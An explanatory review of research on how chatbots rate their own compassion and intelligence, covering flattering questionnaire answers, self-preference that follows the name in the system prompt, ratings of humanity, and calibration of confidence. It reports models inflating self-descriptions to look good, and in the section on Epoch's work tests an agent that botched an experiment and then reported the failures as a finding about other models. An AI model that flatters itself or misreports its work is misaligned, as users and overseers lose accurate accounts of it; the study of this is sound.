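Reverse-coding showed how much of the shift acquiescence could explain. With every item worded towards its trait, GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points. With every item reversed by means of a negation, it was 0.38 points, still in the flattering direction. If the model had simply agreed more as the prompts grew longer, reversing the items should have reversed the shift. Suppose that flattery F and acquiescence A simply add up for ordinary items and oppose each other for reversed ones:

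F + A = 0.76 and F − A = 0.38

Then F is 0.57 and A is 0.19, so flattery accounts for about three quarters of the shift. This calculation is rough, because models may also read negated sentences less accurately. Salecha and colleagues conclude only that acquiescence can't be the whole cause. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

When prompts contained ten items instead of one, scores moved by 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and newer models generally shifted more, but that trend may not have continued. In the therapy study by Khadangi and colleagues, ChatGPT looked healthier when it received a whole questionnaire at once, while Gemini 3.0 Pro looked slightly more anxious.

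In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, tentatively suggests that the models' training text contained examples of this behaviour, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, then encouraged it. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not compare models before and after the reinforcement learning.

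A shift in scores also doesn't show which score is right. GPT-4's agreeableness score of 3.64 may have been too low, or its score of 4.41 too high. We could only tell by independently measuring how it treats people.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a way to reduce flattering answers. They had nine models play fifty invented people with known personalities, and told the models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction changed the scores a lot. The researchers then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally flattering, and asked the models which one fitted better. With this format, the scores changed much less and still largely matched the personalities the models were playing.

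The experiment measures how far models go in giving flattering answers when asked to, and they may not go as far unprompted. The method is also hard to apply to a casual question. Asking a chatbot whether "compassionate" or "curious" describes it better reveals only a preference between two words, and Okada and colleagues needed thirty pairs and a statistical model to turn such preferences into trait scores.

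### Flattery that every model shares

Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between 56 models. That figure doesn't measure how much of a self-rating is flattery, because their method counts flattery as part of the trait.

They start from each model's average answer to ordinary items, F, and its average answer to reverse-worded items, R, before any rescoring. Across many models, bias moves the two averages together and the trait moves them apart, which shows in their covariance, an unscaled version of correlation:

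Cov(F, R) = variance of bias − variance of trait

If ρ is the correlation between F and R, and there are enough items for random noise to average out, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2

For agreeableness, ρ was 0.61 among the models, which gives a share of about 81%. Among people it was −0.69, which gives about 16%.

Flattery raises F and lowers R, just as real compassion would, and Meyer and colleagues state that social desirability would appear as trait variance in their analysis. The formula also uses only differences between models. If all 56 models inflated their agreeableness by the same amount, that inflation would add nothing to either variance. So the 81 to 90% is not the share of any one chatbot's score of 8 that comes from bias.

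The observed directional bias varied between models, with some favouring high numbers and others low ones. It can therefore push an individual score up or down, but it can't explain why nearly all models lean towards flattering answers. This variation also differs from what one would expect if post-training had simply taught the models to agree with everything.

Once the researchers removed this bias, most models' trait estimates lay close to the middle of the scale rather than at its flattering end. This is partly because most of the models were open ones with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and partly because the researchers gave the model each item in a fresh session. GPT-4 also scored between 2.87 and 3.64 on every trait when Salecha and colleagues gave it one item at a time. The lean towards flattering answers seems to depend on the model and on how obvious it is that the question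 is a test, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for it.

### The name in the system prompt

If a chatbot praises itself because it knows its own merits, it should keep praising the same model even when told that it is a different one. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji tested this in 72 experiments, reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible". The model had to write one of the names beside each word. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model put its own name beside every good word and its rival's beside every bad one.

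On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, which programmers use to connect to the model, the preference disappeared. They suspected that the website's system prompt tells the model its name and that GPT-4o did not know which model it was without that prompt. When they asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

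They then added a single line to the system prompt, giving either the true name or the rival's:

| Identity in the system prompt | GPT-4o prefers GPT to Gemini | GPT-4o prefers GPT to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o's preference followed the name the prompt gave it. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that when the prompt called it ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99% to 56%, close to no preference, but didn't reverse. The underlying model was the same in every row of the table, so GPT-4o's praise for "GPT" can't have come from knowledge of its own strengths.

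Lehr and colleagues checked several other explanations. Models gave the same praise to a made-up model called Kingo when the prompt said that was their own name, even though no training text could have recommended it. The prompt "You are ChatGPT" produced a preference for GPT, but "You are not ChatGPT" did not, so mentioning the name was not enough. When the prompt gave no identity, the models still linked good words to "me" and bad words to "them".

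The researchers also argue that the models were not just playing a role, because instructions to be neutral barely reduced the preference. This argument is weaker, because a model can write in the voice of a named assistant and still treat "be neutral" as an instruction to that assistant. The simplest reading is that these models had learned to connect whoever is speaking with good things.

The percentages also make the preference look stronger than it is. A model that would rate itself 8.1 and its rival 8.0 could choose its own name every time and score 100%. When Lehr and colleagues asked for ratings on seven-point scales, such as ratings of a job applicant who had praised one model and dismissed another, the differences were often smaller than a quarter of a point. Self-ratings of compassion might change just as little when the model's name changes. Anyone with access to the system prompt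 could test this by telling the same model that it is ChatGPT, then Claude, then Kingo, and asking it to rate its compassion each time.

### A character produced by training

The closest large study to plain self-rating is *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, by Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) at the University of Vermont. The researchers asked 22 models to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between the opposites in each of 464 pairs, such as cruel and kind. They put each pair in a separate prompt and told the models to describe their typical behaviour rather than their ideals. They then compared the profiles with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, which they had condensed into six dimensions, including one from fool to hero and one from angel to demon.

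All the models classed as closed leaned towards hero and angel, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only slightly. GPT-5.0's closest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek* and Janet, the all-knowing helper in *The Good Place*. Many open models gave weaker or contradictory self-descriptions. Llama 4 came out as kind and respectful but also traitorous and incompetent. Qwen3-14B was altruistic but had a low IQ, and Qwen2.5-32B described itself as lewd, genocidal and traitorous.

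To measure how consistent each profile was, Prama and colleagues predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, based on how traits correlate in the fictional characters. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 for the closed group and from −0.03 to 0.49 for the open group. A high correlation means the profile resembles a believable character. It isn't evidence that the profile describes the model accurately, because a well-written fictional hero would also score highly.

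There are two reasons to be careful about the contrast between the open and closed models. The paper gives a temperature of 1.0 for all ratings in its account of data collection, but zero for the closed models in its results. If the open models ran at 1.0 and the closed ones at zero, random sampling would have made the open profiles noisier. The paper also lists DeepSeek V3 as an open model but groups it with the closed ones in the results, where it scores 0.77. This suggests the important difference between the groups may not be whether a company publishes its model.

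A tendency to choose one end of the scale could also produce strange profiles. The paper prints "kind" to the right of "cruel" but "incompetent" to the right of "competent", so a model that tends to choose high numbers would come out as kind and incompetent, as Llama 4 did. Meyer and colleagues found this kind of directional bias in many open models. Presenting every pair in both orders would show whether Llama 4's ratings reflect a confused self-image or only a tendency to choose one part of the scale.

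Prama and colleagues also compared the self-ratings with the traits developers say they want. Two annotators read public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and counted the passages that matched each pair of traits. The most frequent traits were knowledgeable (26 passages), competent (25) and obedient (25). Nearly all the models compared rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, but their ratings for obedience differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated itself nearer the obedient end, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 rated themselves further towards rebellious, even though DeepSeek's documents stress compliance.

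The match on knowledge and competence fits the idea that models describe the character their developers intended, but it would also appear if the models had learned the general idea that AI assistants know a lot. The disagreement over obedience shows that a developer's stated aim doesn't translate directly into a self-rating. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports something similar for deference. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98, although developers train assistants to follow instructions.

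These comparisons can't establish that training causes flattering scores. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, in which further training on wrong trivia answers turned favourable moral self-ratings into unfavourable ones.

If training shapes how models describe themselves, models with similar training should give similar self-descriptions. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, studied the models' characters without asking for self-ratings. They offered nine models from different developers two traits at a time, from a list of 144, and told them to adopt one in their reply without naming it. Another model judged which trait the reply showed. After 10,256 choices per model, the researchers ranked the traits with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

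The models' rankings correlated at 0.76 on average, and at 0.91 for the Claude and GPT models. Traits such as systematic, methodical and analytical ranked near the top. Every model ranked foolish and sycophantic among its bottom fifteen, and the models tended to avoid being remorseful. They differed most on traits in the middle, such as poetic and playful. Krishna and colleagues suggest that developers use similar text, human raters and safety rules.

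If ChatGPT and Claude both rate their intelligence at 8, the second score adds less evidence than an independent opinion would, because similar training may have produced both. Both scores could still be accurate, since both systems are capable.

The models aren't identical, though. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings of words from ten open models, on scales such as how pleasant or how moral a word is. After they separated out shared opinion, each model's general habits in using the scale, and random noise, they found that an average of 16.9% of the variation came from particular models' reactions to particular words. This shows that models can have stable differences for a self-rating to pick up, but because the models were rating words, it doesn't show that a model can describe itself.

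### Modesty about feelings

Post-training can also lower scores. A developer may teach a chatbot to avoid claiming human experiences, and the chatbot may then say it has no feelings whenever a question seems to assume them. This could lower compassion scores more than intelligence scores, because compassion in the everyday sense includes feeling for someone who suffers, while a chatbot can claim intelligence by pointing to the problems it solves.

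None of the experiments above tested this hypothesis. The nearest support is a remark by Meyer and colleagues that many questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body, which language models lack, or a will, which they may lack. GPT-5's scores were flattering on four traits but ordinary on extraversion. The ordinary score might reflect the same reluctance to claim to live a human life, but there are many other possible reasons.

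Some of the evidence counts against the hypothesis. GPT-5 scored well above people on agreeableness, and most of the Vermont models placed themselves towards the kind end of the scale. The hypothesis could still be right if models treat kindness as a way of behaving and compassion as a feeling, but that also needs testing.

If the hypothesis is right, self-flattery learned from human writing should raise chatbots' compassion scores more than their intelligence scores, as it does in people, but trained modesty should also lower the compassion scores more. A 7 for compassion could therefore be the result of two strong effects that cancel out.

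A simple experiment could test whether modesty about inner experience explains why models rate their compassion lower than their intelligence. A researcher would ask a model to rate itself on four definitions, each in a separate session: compassion as responding helpfully to people in distress, compassion as feeling their distress, intelligence as solving problems, and intelligence as consciously understanding them. If modesty is the cause, scores should drop for felt compassion and conscious understanding, and the two definitions based on behaviour should score about equally. If compassion scores lower than intelligence even when both are defined by behaviour, something else must be the cause.

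## How chatbots score humanity beside themselves

People who ask a chatbot to rate itself often ask it to rate humanity too. If it gives itself an 8 for compassion and humanity a 5, the 5 is harder to interpret, because "humanity" can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of humanity

| Meaning | What the score describes | Compassion score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The typical person | Someone in the middle of the population | 7 |
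| The average of all people | Everyone's scores added up and divided by the number of people | 5.2 |
| The species' record | What people have done together, from famine relief to slavery | 4 |
| People at their best | Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger | 10 |

A few very low scores can pull the average below the typical person's score. If seven of ten people score 7 and the other three score 1, the typical person scores 7 but the average is 5.2. The species' record also includes the actions of armies and governments, which may depend little on how kind the typical person is. So a model could give all four scores without contradicting itself.

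Humanity's record would probably score higher for intelligence than the typical person would. Our species has developed vaccines and landed on the Moon, but hardly anyone could have done either alone.

A chatbot might give itself an 8 for compassion because its replies are patient, and humanity a 4 because of its wars. The first score is based on how the chatbot behaves in conversation, while the second is based on several thousand years of history. It would be fairer to ask the chatbot to compare itself with "a typical adult talking to someone who is upset".

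No controlled study appears to have asked chatbots to score humanity's intelligence and compassion directly. The closest evidence comes from personality questionnaires that models answer as a typical human would. In these, "humanity" means the typical person, and intelligence is not measured.

### Personality Bench

In a 2026 project called Personality Bench, 31 models answered 13 questionnaires, once as themselves and once as a typical human. EarthPilot, which calls itself a research lab, runs the project and publishes the results itself. EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* reports 129,720 answers. On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, the models rated the typical human as less open, agreeable and conscientious than themselves, and as more neurotic by 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

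*The role of personality in the thoughts, feelings, and behaviors of students* used a 50-item questionnaire from the same source. Its example of an agreeableness item, "Sympathize with others' feelings", is close to compassion, but its example for openness, "Have a vivid imagination", is fairly far from intelligence.

The figures work out to thirty answers per request. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly when it answered questions in large batches. Batching could therefore have widened the gap here, if it raises a model's scores for itself more than its scores for other people.

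The models' self-ratings also changed a lot between versions. Narcissism fell from 4.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a bigger change than the neuroticism gap. Agreeableness in Anthropic's largest models fell from 5.00 to 4.42 over several releases, then rose to 4.64 with Claude Fable 5. A new release can therefore change the gap between how a model rates itself and how it rates the typical human, even if its ratings of the human stay the same.

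A similar comparison with a better documented design comes from Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item per request. One prompt didn't say who was answering, while another asked for the answers of a prototypical human and told the model not to answer as an AI. For each item, they compared how much the models disagreed with each other under the two prompts:

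variance ratio = variance with no respondent named / variance when answering as a human

Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios. The models agreed fairly well about a typical human's empathy, but much less when the prompt didn't specify a human. They failed to give a usable number for 7.1% of the items when the prompt named no respondent, compared with 3.1% when they answered as a human. The gap between a chatbot's compassion score and humanity's may therefore depend largely on whether the chatbot claims empathy at all.

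Plisiecki and colleagues warn that asking for a prototypical human may encourage answers that follow a conventional idea of people. The same could apply to EarthPilot's "typical human".

### The typical human and real people

A gap between two of a model's scores doesn't show which of them is wrong. To find out, we need the scores of real people. Let S be the model's neuroticism score for itself, H its score for the typical human, and N the average score of real people on the same questionnaire. Then

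H − S = (H − N) + (N − S)

The first bracket is the model's error in scoring people, and the second is how much lower it scores itself than people. In Personality Bench, the two add up to 1.69.

*The Impact of Our Personality on Others*, a Lithuanian study, used the 50-item questionnaire and provides a rough value for N. Its 96 participants rated their own neuroticism at 3.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The gap of 1.69 would then have the following implications:

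| Models' score for themselves (S) | Their typical human (H) | Error about people (H − N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.69 | −0.51 |
| 1.5 | 3.19 | −0.01 |
| 2.0 | 3.69 | +0.49 |
| 2.5 | 4.19 | +0.99 |

If the models rated themselves at 1.5 on average, they rated the typical human almost exactly as neurotic as the Lithuanians rated themselves. If they rated themselves at 2.0, they overstated people's neuroticism by about 0.6 standard deviations. Even then, 1.20 of the 1.69 points would come from the models rating themselves low.

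Other results suggest that the true value of S is near the middle rows. *SAC* (2025) used a different questionnaire, and every model scored 2 or less for anxiety. In the comparison with human averages described earlier, GPT-5 scored 2.11 for neuroticism. So the gap could reflect an accurate picture of people or a moderately gloomy one, but in either case the models rated themselves as unusually calm.

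These calculations are only as accurate as the human figure, which comes from 96 Lithuanians and is not a norm for humanity. Some studies score this questionnaire for emotional stability instead of neuroticism. The Lithuanian study labels its scale neuroticism, but if it was actually scored for emotional stability, N would be 2.80 and every error in the table would rise by 0.40.

The Lithuanians rated their own agreeableness at 3.70, while observers in the same study gave an average of 3.37. A model that scores 5.00 would be 1.30 points above its estimate for a typical human even if that estimate matched people's self-ratings exactly, and 1.63 points above if it matched the observers' ratings. Self-ratings are the right check when a model answers a questionnaire as a person would, but observers' ratings may be better when someone asks it what people are like.

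The traits closest to compassion and intelligence show a similar gap. All the models in *SAC* scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for both warmth and intellect. People's averages on such questionnaires tend to be near 3, though this is a rough rule rather than a norm for these items. Using that average and the typical human spread given in the paper, the models would be about 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations above the average person.

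Models don't always describe themselves more favourably than people describe themselves. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared 15 people with the chatbots they regularly used, on 40 scales. The chatbots scored lower for anxiety and depression but higher on several scales of aggression and hostility. They also scored higher on measures of social desirability, which makes their low anxiety and depression scores harder to trust. The sample was very small, but the human scores came from real people rather than a model's guess about them.

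### Whether a lower score means contempt

EarthPilot headlined its result "Every frontier AI thinks you're a mess." The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared it in a post titled *What do the AIs think of us?*. Both present the scores as the models' opinion of us, and readers could easily conclude that chatbots look down on people.

Chatbots rate themselves as less neurotic than a typical person, but this is weak evidence of contempt for people. One of the questionnaire's items is "Am easily disturbed". A model that has learned to deny having feelings will reject this item for itself, and can still reasonably rate a typical person as easily disturbed at times.

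Lower scores for people on agreeableness and conscientiousness sound more like criticism, but they don't necessarily show contempt. Most people also rate themselves above a typical peer, and we don't usually conclude that they despise their peers. Contempt should at least make a model score people lower than the evidence justifies, and it should also affect how the model treats them, but Personality Bench didn't measure either effect.

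The gap could also come from the habit of favouring whoever is speaking, which Lehr and colleagues found in their word tests. To check this, a researcher could tell a model that it is a human and ask it to rate itself and a typical AI assistant. If the model then rates the human as calmer and kinder than the assistant, the original gap is little evidence of how it views people. If it still rates the human lower, it views people less favourably even when speaking as one.

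### Predicting what people will guess

Models sometimes seem to overestimate people. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which every player chooses a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins.

If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this should choose 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33.3 should choose 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. Lower guesses reflect more steps of reasoning, or an expectation that the other players will take more steps.

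The researchers ran 16 versions of the game, based on earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each of five models in each version. In four versions with 18 players, the human averages are known, so we can also calculate roughly which number would have won against those people:

| Opponents (fraction) | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
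|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (1/2) | 27.05 | 13.5 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 12.72 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| Undergraduates (2/3) | 36.73 | 24.5 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 16.22 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| First-year economics students (2/3) | 29.31 | 19.5 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 20.56 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
| Game theory conference audience (2/3) | 18.98 | 12.7 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 15.34 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

The models guessed lower than people did in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players see theirs. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

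Whether the numbers support this depends on what the models were trying to do. The prompt told them that they belonged to the same group as their opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. If a model was imitating a student, its guess should match the students' average. The low guesses would then suggest that the model imagined a student who reasons further than real students do.

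If the model was trying to beat the students, it should have guessed the winning number. By that standard, the guesses were too low in 11 of the 20 comparisons and too high in 9. Llama 4 Maverick always guessed too low, as expected from HSE University's account, but GPT-4o guessed too high in three out of four games. Against the conference audience, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed even higher than the people had.

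A high guess might also reflect weak reasoning rather than a low opinion of the opponents. When the researchers tested Llama models of different sizes in the first of these games, guesses averaged 49.29 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 20.80 for the one with 405 billion. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, another study of the game, Lu (2025) found that models took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people had in earlier experiments.

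*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models overrate human reasoning. It compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. People make the same mistake about each other, so the cause need not be specific to AI.

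### Overrating people and still ranking them lower

A model can overrate human reasoning and still rank people below itself. If people's reasoning deserves a 5, and a model gives people a 6 and itself a 9, it has overrated people by one point and ranked them three points below itself.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three types of opponent: humans, other AI models and "AI models like you". In the 21 models that told the opponents apart, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

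Kim concludes that these models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning". But a player who guesses 20 to win expects an average of about 30, which is close to the economics students' 29.31 and overestimates how far the other undergraduates, who averaged 36.73, reasoned. The models guessed as if AIs reason further than people. This ranking was partly accurate, since about half of the 28 models chose 0 against AI opponents, and it didn't require a low estimate of people. Kim used only one wording for each type of opponent and notes that the results may depend on it.

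Overrating people's strategic reasoning and underrating their character would be separate errors, but the training text could plausibly produce both. Textbooks explain games by working through the clever solution, so a model asked what a stranger will choose may predict something too close to that solution. Novels, news and advice forums contain a lot of conflict and distress, so a model asked to describe a typical person may describe someone too anxious or unkind. None of these studies tested this explanation.

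The evidence is also stronger for the error about reasoning than for the one about character. Liu and colleagues checked models' predictions about reasoning against people's actual decisions. The best-known figure for character is a 1.69-point gap between two scores that the models themselves gave, and much of that gap may come from the models' ratings of their own calmness.

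## Self-rated intelligence against tested ability

Self-ratings of intelligence should be easier to check than those of calmness or kindness, because researchers regularly test AI models on mathematics, coding, science and law. But it is hard to compare a chatbot's 8 out of 10 with its test results, because they come as dozens of separate scores and the rating question doesn't specify how to combine them.

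### What would make an 8 true

A self-rating of 8 for intelligence can be true or false only if the comparison group, the tasks, and the weight of each task are specified. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses the standard of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard, though it still falls well behind people in some areas. His definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and including them would probably lower the score.

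Choosing the tasks still leaves the question of how to weight them. If s(i) is the score on task i and w(i) is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then

overall score = Σ w(i) s(i)

Suppose a model has the following scores out of 10 (all figures are invented):

| Task | Score | Equal weights | A mathematician's weights | A research manager's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems | 10 | 25% | 60% | 10% |
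| Writing code | 9 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Planning open-ended research | 5 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Designing a clear chart | 4 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall** | | **7.0** | **8.7** | **5.5** |

A self-rating of 8 would be too low by the mathematician's weights and much too high by the research manager's. The weights matter only because the model's abilities are uneven. If it had scored 7 on every task, all three sets of weights would give 7.

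Real models are uneven enough that weighting their abilities differently can change their ranking. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Weighting the overall score at 60% and the software score at 40% gives both models 165.2.

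The same happened with their successors in November 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first, despite its weak software engineering. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where Kan and colleagues expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately omits fields such as government and real estate. Both rankings are defensible because they measure different things.

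Two models with nearly the same score on the capabilities index can still differ greatly at actual work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard. The tasks all came from one organisation, so another employer might find a different gap.

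The percentages are also easy to misread. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on the grading list, but a manager would still reject or revise it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had watched Astra solve mathematics problems would be unlikely to predict that mistake, and a single intelligence score wouldn't reveal it.

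### Eight models rank themselves

Asking for a rank instead of a score specifies which models each model should compare itself with. In Opper's public poll *Among these 8 models, what's your rank of intelligence?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked themselves first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and Perplexity's Sonar Pro third. GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 all chose fourth. All eight therefore placed themselves in the top half, but without ties only four can belong there, so at least four must have ranked themselves too high.

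Fourth place is a sensible guess for a model that knows nothing about the others, and several replies mentioned not knowing which models the others were. If all eight ranks are equally likely, a guess of fourth is wrong by two places on average, compared with 3.5 places for a guess of first. A guess of fifth would have the same average error as fourth, but no model gave that answer.

The poll illustrates the reasons models give for their rankings, but it recorded only one reply per model, so it is not evidence of how accurately they rank themselves. The models that chose fourth mostly cited modesty and uncertainty. Kimi K2.5 called claiming the top rank "speculative arrogance" and claiming the bottom "false modesty". Gemini cited its "state-of-the-art" language understanding, which sounds like a product description. GPT-5.4 ranked itself fourth and Gemini ranked itself first, although search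 results cited by Sonar Pro gave both GPT-5.4 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro 57 points on an intelligence index. This suggests that the two differ more in how they present themselves than in what they can do.

### How well people judge their own intelligence

People aren't very good at rating their own intelligence either. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, pooled 278 correlations between self-assessed intelligence and scores on standardized intelligence tests, from 115 samples totaling 36,833 people. The average correlation was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33). For 193 of the 278 correlations, people assessed themselves by answering a single question, much like the one users ask chatbots.

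IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a correlation of 0.30, people who rate themselves one standard deviation above the average self-rating have an expected IQ of

100 + 0.30 × 15 = 104.5

Their actual scores would vary around 104.5 with a standard deviation of about 14.3, only slightly less than the 15 for people in general. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating has the higher IQ about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes both measures follow bell curves.

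People judge some abilities better than others. Patzl and colleagues found the highest correlations for numerical ability, possibly because everyday sums, such as splitting a restaurant bill, give immediate feedback. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* cites recent correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 for numerical intelligence and much lower ones, some negligible, for spatial and verbal intelligence. It also mentions researchers who think self-estimates may have more in common with personality traits than with ability. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* reports correlations from 0.09 to 0.63 across 22 meta-analyses of skills ranging from medicine to sport.

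Naming a comparison group makes a score easier to interpret, but it may not make people better judges of their own ability. In Patzl and colleagues' simpler analyses, self-ratings correlated more strongly with tested ability when the scale asked people to compare themselves with others. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for who the participants were and which ability they were rating.

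These results are a useful standard for chatbots, but a chatbot's self-rating may not be as informative as a person's. People can draw on years of school marks and comparisons with classmates. Training also rewards models for correct answers, but it is unclear whether they learn anything from this that they could use to rate themselves.

### Confidence in a single answer

Asking a model how confident it is in one answer avoids most of these problems, because the answer is right or wrong. Researchers don't have to choose a comparison group or weigh skill in mathematics against skill in design.

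A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares the two figures in each group:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

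where n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers.

Calibration doesn't require a model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers measure that ability with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Three invented models, each with 80 correct answers out of 100, show the difference:

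| Model | Confidence | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every answer | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 90% for 50 answers (45 correct), 70% for the other 50 (35 correct) | 80% | 0.66 |
| C | 99% for the 80 correct answers, 95% for the 20 wrong ones | 98.2% | 1.00 |

Model A's confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, even though they are perfectly calibrated. Model C's scores are much too high but more useful, because a user who knew how they differ between right and wrong answers could find every mistake.

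In the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They measured confidence by reading the probability the model gave to each letter, rather than asking it for a percentage. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved when the prompt included worked examples and got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Models that had been through post-training seemed poorly calibrated at first, but changing the temperature largely corrected this.

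Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question. Models trained on trivia partly predicted which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The researchers note that such a model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it can answer itself, and they found only a small effect specific to the individual model.

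These models are very old. The results are also only indirect evidence about a self-rating, such as an 8 for intelligence, because they concern probabilities inside the model rather than a number it writes out.

### Overconfidence in models and people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, instead asked five models and people recruited online how confident they were in their answers. The questions were yes-or-no reasoning problems, generated by a program, that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The people answered 66% of them correctly and estimated 70%, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models' overconfidence ranged from about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 points for GPT-3.5.

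Confidence was also less informative at lower levels. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. At that rate, a model that is right 83% of the time at 100% confidence is right only 58% of the time at 90% confidence. People showed the opposite pattern. They were right 81% of the time when completely sure and 54% of the time when they thought they were guessing.

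A general self-rating of intelligence has to show which model is better, so comparisons between models matter more than comparisons between one model's answers. The stronger models got many more questions right, but all five were about equally confident on average. Confidence helped to separate one model's good answers from its bad ones, but it hardly showed which model was better.

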